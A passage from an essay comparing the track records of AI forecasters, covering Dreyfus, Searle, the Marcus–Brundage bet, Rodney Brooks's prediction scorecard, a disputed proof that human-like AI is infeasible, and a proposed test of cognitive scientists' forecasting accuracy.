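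The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked this optimism in *Alchemy and AI*, a 1965 paper for RAND, and in his 1972 book *What Computers Can't Do*. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) compares the 1965 paper with the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop. Simon and Newell attended the workshop, which gave AI its name. Its organizers hoped ten people could make a "significant advance" in one summer on at least one of several problems, including getting machines to use language and form concepts.

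Armstrong and colleagues think a sensible reader in the 1960s would have trusted the Dartmouth organizers over Dreyfus. The organizers had designed computers and programming languages, and they had divided the problem into parts. Computers could already do calculations that had required highly skilled people, so nobody had much reason to suspect that understanding English would be harder. One warning sign was that the IBM 701, a leading computer of the time, had about nine kilobytes of memory, so expecting such a machine to think meant assuming that most of the brain's processing was unnecessary.

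Dreyfus had no background in AI but was right about a good deal:

- The optimism would fade, because early successes in AI had repeatedly led to grand claims and then to unexpected difficulties.
- Computers would have trouble with ambiguous language.
- People recognize objects partly through unconscious processes and depend heavily on context, which the programs of the time did not capture.

Armstrong and colleagues also give Dreyfus credit for predicting that decent chess programs were a long way off. That is generous, since the program Mac Hack beat him in 1967. They say he was wrong to think that computers might be near their limit and that intelligent machines would have to be "non-digital automata".

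That error looks larger now than it did in 2014, because today's language models run on digital computers and usually cope well with ambiguous sentences. In 1965, Dreyfus was the better guide to what AI would do by 1985, but Simon and Newell were the better guides to 2025, since AI has gone far beyond their goals in chess and mathematics. Dreyfus saw what programs built from hand-written rules were missing, but did not foresee that researchers would switch to systems that learn from examples.

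Dreyfus is also only one philosopher. When Armstrong announced the paper online, a reader objected that the researchers had probably picked Dreyfus because he turned out to be partly right. A fairer sample would include John Lucas, who argued in 1961 that a theorem of logic rules out machines with human minds, and John Searle, who used his "Chinese room" argument in 1980 to claim that a program could answer questions in Chinese without understanding the language. Armstrong and colleagues draw three forecasts from Searle's ideas. They count as correct the forecasts that AI based on hand-written symbols would fail and that philosophical work on the gap between manipulating symbols and understanding them could help people design better AI. Their evidence for both is that the field moved away from hand-written symbols, which supports the first more directly. The third forecast was that a team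 using brain-like components would be more likely to succeed than one programming ordinary computers, and progress on ordinary chips now counts against it. Searle might have rejected the forecasts about which kinds of AI would succeed, because he said his argument set no limit on what machines could do.

It is hard to say which group Simon belongs to. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, quote Simon's view that AI aims both to get computers to do smart things and to simulate people to find out how they work. Simon pursued both goals, and later won a Nobel Prize in economics. One of the four failed predictions was about psychology, Simon's own subject. If Simon and Newell count as cognitive scientists, the early record is evidence against the idea that studying the mind helps people forecast AI.

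### Gary Marcus's bets

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who studied how children learn language, is among the best-known critics of current AI. In his 2022 essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, he gave no date or measure, so nobody can score his claim, though ChatGPT came out later that year and benchmark results have improved greatly since. Marcus has also made forecasts that people can check. In *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*, Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) offered Musk a bet against his optimism about AI, but he did not take it.

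The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, who had recently left OpenAI, did accept a bet with Marcus. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists ten tasks, and Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027. The tasks include following the plot of a new film, mastering the basics of almost any new video game, writing legal briefs without inventing cases, and producing 10,000 lines of bug-free code. The list leaves out physical tasks such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen.

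Marcus staked $2,000 and Brundage $20,000. If p is the probability that AI does at least eight tasks, Brundage breaks even when

2,000 × p = 20,000 × (1 − p)

which gives p = 10/11, or about 91%. The odds therefore express great confidence on Brundage's part, but they reveal little about Marcus, who would break even with only a 9% chance of winning. The money is also a weaker incentive than it looks, because both have promised to donate their stakes to charity whatever happens. The winner only gets to choose where the loser's money goes.

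Three of the tasks are much harder than the rest: writing Pulitzer-caliber books, writing Oscar-caliber screenplays and making Nobel-caliber discoveries, all with little or no human help. If AI fails at all three, Marcus wins even if it can do everything else. Suppose AI is certain to manage the other seven tasks and has an independent 20% chance at each of these three. Brundage then wins if AI manages at least one of them, which has a probability of 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%.

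In January 2025, 54 forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning. But Metaculus also showed a 96% chance that AI would manage more than two of a separate set of Marcus's challenges before 2030. Forecasters can therefore expect Marcus to win this bet and still expect AI to do much of what he doubted.

The judges have not ruled on any of the tasks. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution makes the scientific discovery task look much closer to being solved than it did when the bet began, though the judges would have to decide whether a result in mathematics counts. jessicata quotes Marcus's shorter-term forecast that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025. He was almost certainly right, because AI could not yet do the three hardest tasks and still made too many mistakes for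 several of the others.

### Rodney Brooks's scorecard

On January 1, 2018, the roboticist Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the robot-vacuum maker iRobot, published predictions, with dates, about cars, robots, AI and space travel. He has scored them every year since, most recently in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) and in a midyear review, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026). The table lists some of the predictions.

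| Prediction from 2018 | Result so far |
|---|---|
| Electric cars reach 30% of US sales no earlier than 2027 | Right: under 8.5% in 2025 |
| Driverless taxis in 50 big US cities no earlier than 2028 | Very likely right: the leading company, Waymo, served five at the end of 2025 |
| A robot that helps elderly people with several physical tasks, such as washing, no earlier than 2028 | Very likely right: no reliable demonstration of even one |
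| A driverless taxi that takes people anywhere they choose within part of a city, no earlier than 2032 | Probably wrong: Waymo offered something close to this in San Francisco by the end of 2024 |
| The "next big thing" in AI after deep learning arrives between 2023 and 2027 | Disputed |
| Tourist flights to the edge of space more than once a week by 2026 | Wrong: both companies have paused flights |

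Brooks does not fully accept the Waymo result as a miss, because remote workers sometimes tell the cars what to do. But Brooks allows such help when counting cities for the 2028 prediction. By the same standard, the 2032 prediction was about eight years too late.

Brooks counts his prediction of a "next big thing" after deep learning as a success because large language models became famous in 2023 and the key research paper had appeared in 2017, as the prediction required. But language models are a form of deep learning, so they probably don't qualify. Brooks also admits to having had no idea that language models would be the breakthrough.

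The form of the predictions favors a pessimist. About four-fifths of the dates in Brooks's tables are either "no earlier than" a given year or "not in my lifetime", which Brooks defines as not before 2050. Such predictions can be wrong only if something happens too soon. Someone who said "no earlier than 2100" about ten inventions would so far be right about seven even if three had since appeared. In the midyear review, Brooks settled seven predictions early. The six that gave an earliest date were right, and the one that gave a latest date was wrong.

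Brooks still did much better than people closer to the business of self-driving cars. He kept a list of 20 forecasts that executives and others had made by 2017, 18 of which were due by the end of 2025. None had come true. He attributes his results to treating the speed of research, hype, deployment and economic change as separate questions. He has worked in AI and robotics since 1976, so he is a domain expert on most of these questions, and his record shows that some specialists are more cautious than their industry.

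People who grade their own forecasts can be too kind to themselves. Armstrong and colleagues asked nine volunteers to judge 172 predictions about 2009 that the inventor Ray Kurzweil had made in 1999, and 42% of their verdicts were "true" or "weakly true". One review that Kurzweil commissioned found 102 of 108 predictions correct, and another found 127 of 147 correct. Brooks publishes the original wording of his forecasts along with his misses, so readers can dispute his grades.

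### A proof that human-level AI is infeasible

The forecasts above came from judgment, but van Rooij and colleagues, a team that includes cognitive scientists and computer scientists, offer a mathematical proof. They conclude that nobody will use machine learning to build a system that thinks like a human in the next few decades.

They imagine an engineer with perfect data on what people do in different situations. The engineer has to find a program A, no longer than some fixed length, whose behavior is human-like slightly more often than chance:

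Pr[A(s) is in Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ| / |B| + ε(n)

Here s is a situation, Bₛ is the set of things a person might do in it, and B is the set of all possible behaviors. The first term on the right is the success rate of random guessing. The second, ε(n), is a small margin that may shrink as the length n of the situation's description grows, but not too quickly. The engineer needs only a modest chance of finding such a program. The proof then runs as follows:

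1. Take a puzzle in which every example is a string of digits with a yes/no label. Either some short program predicts the labels perfectly, or no short program does better than chance. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara has shown that telling these cases apart is intractable, meaning that the work grows impossibly fast as the strings get longer.
2. Suppose the engineer had a fast learning method that always worked.
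3. Run that method on the puzzle's examples, and test the resulting program on new ones.
4. If the program beats chance, the first case holds, and if not, the second does. The method would therefore solve the puzzle quickly, which is impossible, so no such method exists.

Like others of its kind, this result depends on an assumption that most computer scientists accept but nobody has proved, that certain hard problems have no fast solution. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had earlier described a similar possibility in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), that an efficient program simulating the brain might exist but people might never be able to write it.

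Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, finds the error in step 3. The puzzle's examples can follow almost any pattern, including ones designed to be unlearnable, while human behavior is highly structured. For example, a person's chess moves obey the rules of chess. The proof doesn't establish that human behavior is unlearnable, only that no method can learn every pattern, which computer scientists already knew.

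Guerzhoy adds that the same reasoning would imply that computers cannot learn to sort the photographs in ImageNet, a well-known image collection, though they have done so for years. It would even rule out learning to tell bright pictures from dark ones. This objection does not show that machine learning can produce human-like AI, and Guerzhoy does not claim that it does.

Van Rooij and colleagues argue that existing AI seems human-like only in undemanding tests, and that rigorous ones expose large differences. They also write that today's systems fail even their low standard of beating chance. Language models do vastly better than chance, however. If a model picks the next word of a sentence from 50,000 possibilities, and a person might naturally have used any of ten, random guessing would succeed only 0.02% of the time. A defender can reply that the theorem is about what happens as situations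 become ever more complex, but then a forecaster can't use it to tell how complex a situation must be before AI fails.

A system can also be capable without resembling a person. *Artifical intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* measures how hard it is to discover proofs by the general problem of deciding whether a statement has one, which is intractable. Yet according to Todd, AI had solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics by October 2026. Mathematicians want proofs of particular statements, and a method can find many of these even if it doesn't work for every statement.

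### Economists and the evidence from groups

In January 2023, after ChatGPT earned a D on one of his midterms, the economist Bryan Caplan bet the AI researcher Matthew Barnett that no AI would get A's on at least five of six of his exams by January 2029. Caplan knew the subject well, but OpenAI's GPT-4 earned an A on a midterm about two months later, and he lost the bet well before the deadline.

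Caplan had won every public bet he had settled before this one, and he knew exactly what his exams tested. Neither advantage helped him predict how fast AI would improve. But the bet was about AI's capability, and economists have no special claim to expertise in that. Even when forecasting a practical effect, in METR's trial with programmers, economists missed by almost the same amount as machine-learning specialists.

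In LEAP, a broader comparison, Murphy and colleagues found no systematic differences between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists. The differences that did appear were small and rarely statistically significant. If two groups have the same median forecast, their medians will be equally accurate whatever happens, so consulting one profession rather than another would make little difference.

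The panel's design could hide a difference between professions. It groups people by current employer, so a computer scientist who moves to an AI company counts as industry staff. Many of the economists were invited because they study AI and new technology, and they probably follow the same news as the computer scientists. Economists in general may see AI differently. The groups are also fairly small. With about 70 people in each of two groups, their average forecasts have to differ by roughly a third of a standard deviation for the gap to be statistically significant.

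### What a fair test of cognitive scientists would need

LEAP has no category for cognitive scientists or philosophers, and nobody appears to have compared the accuracy of either group's AI forecasts with that of other experts' forecasts. The individual cases can't show how the groups compare, because people become famous for bold predictions rather than typical ones.

For a fair test, researchers could invite random samples of recent authors from a cognitive-science conference and a machine-learning conference, and give both groups the same questions and pay. People trained in both fields, as Simon was, would form a separate group. Superforecasters would answer too, and a trend extrapolation would serve as the baseline.

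Some questions should ask which of two tasks AI will master first, such as explaining a joke in an unfamiliar film or folding a stranger's laundry. Knowing which human abilities are hard to reproduce should help people answer these, while general optimism or pessimism about AI would not. On 100 unrelated pairs, a group would need about 60 correct answers to show that it was not guessing. Machine-learning researchers have not set a high standard, since the order in which respondents to the 2022 survey expected AI to reach its milestones barely matched the actual order.

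Other questions should require probabilities by fixed dates, because a group could be good at ranking tasks and bad at predicting when AI will do them, as Dreyfus's record suggests. Economists would need separate questions about prices, adoption and working hours. The organizers could also show the cognitive scientists' reasoning to half of the machine-learning researchers before they answer. If that half forecast more accurately, cognitive scientists would know something useful about AI's progress even if their own forecasts were worse.
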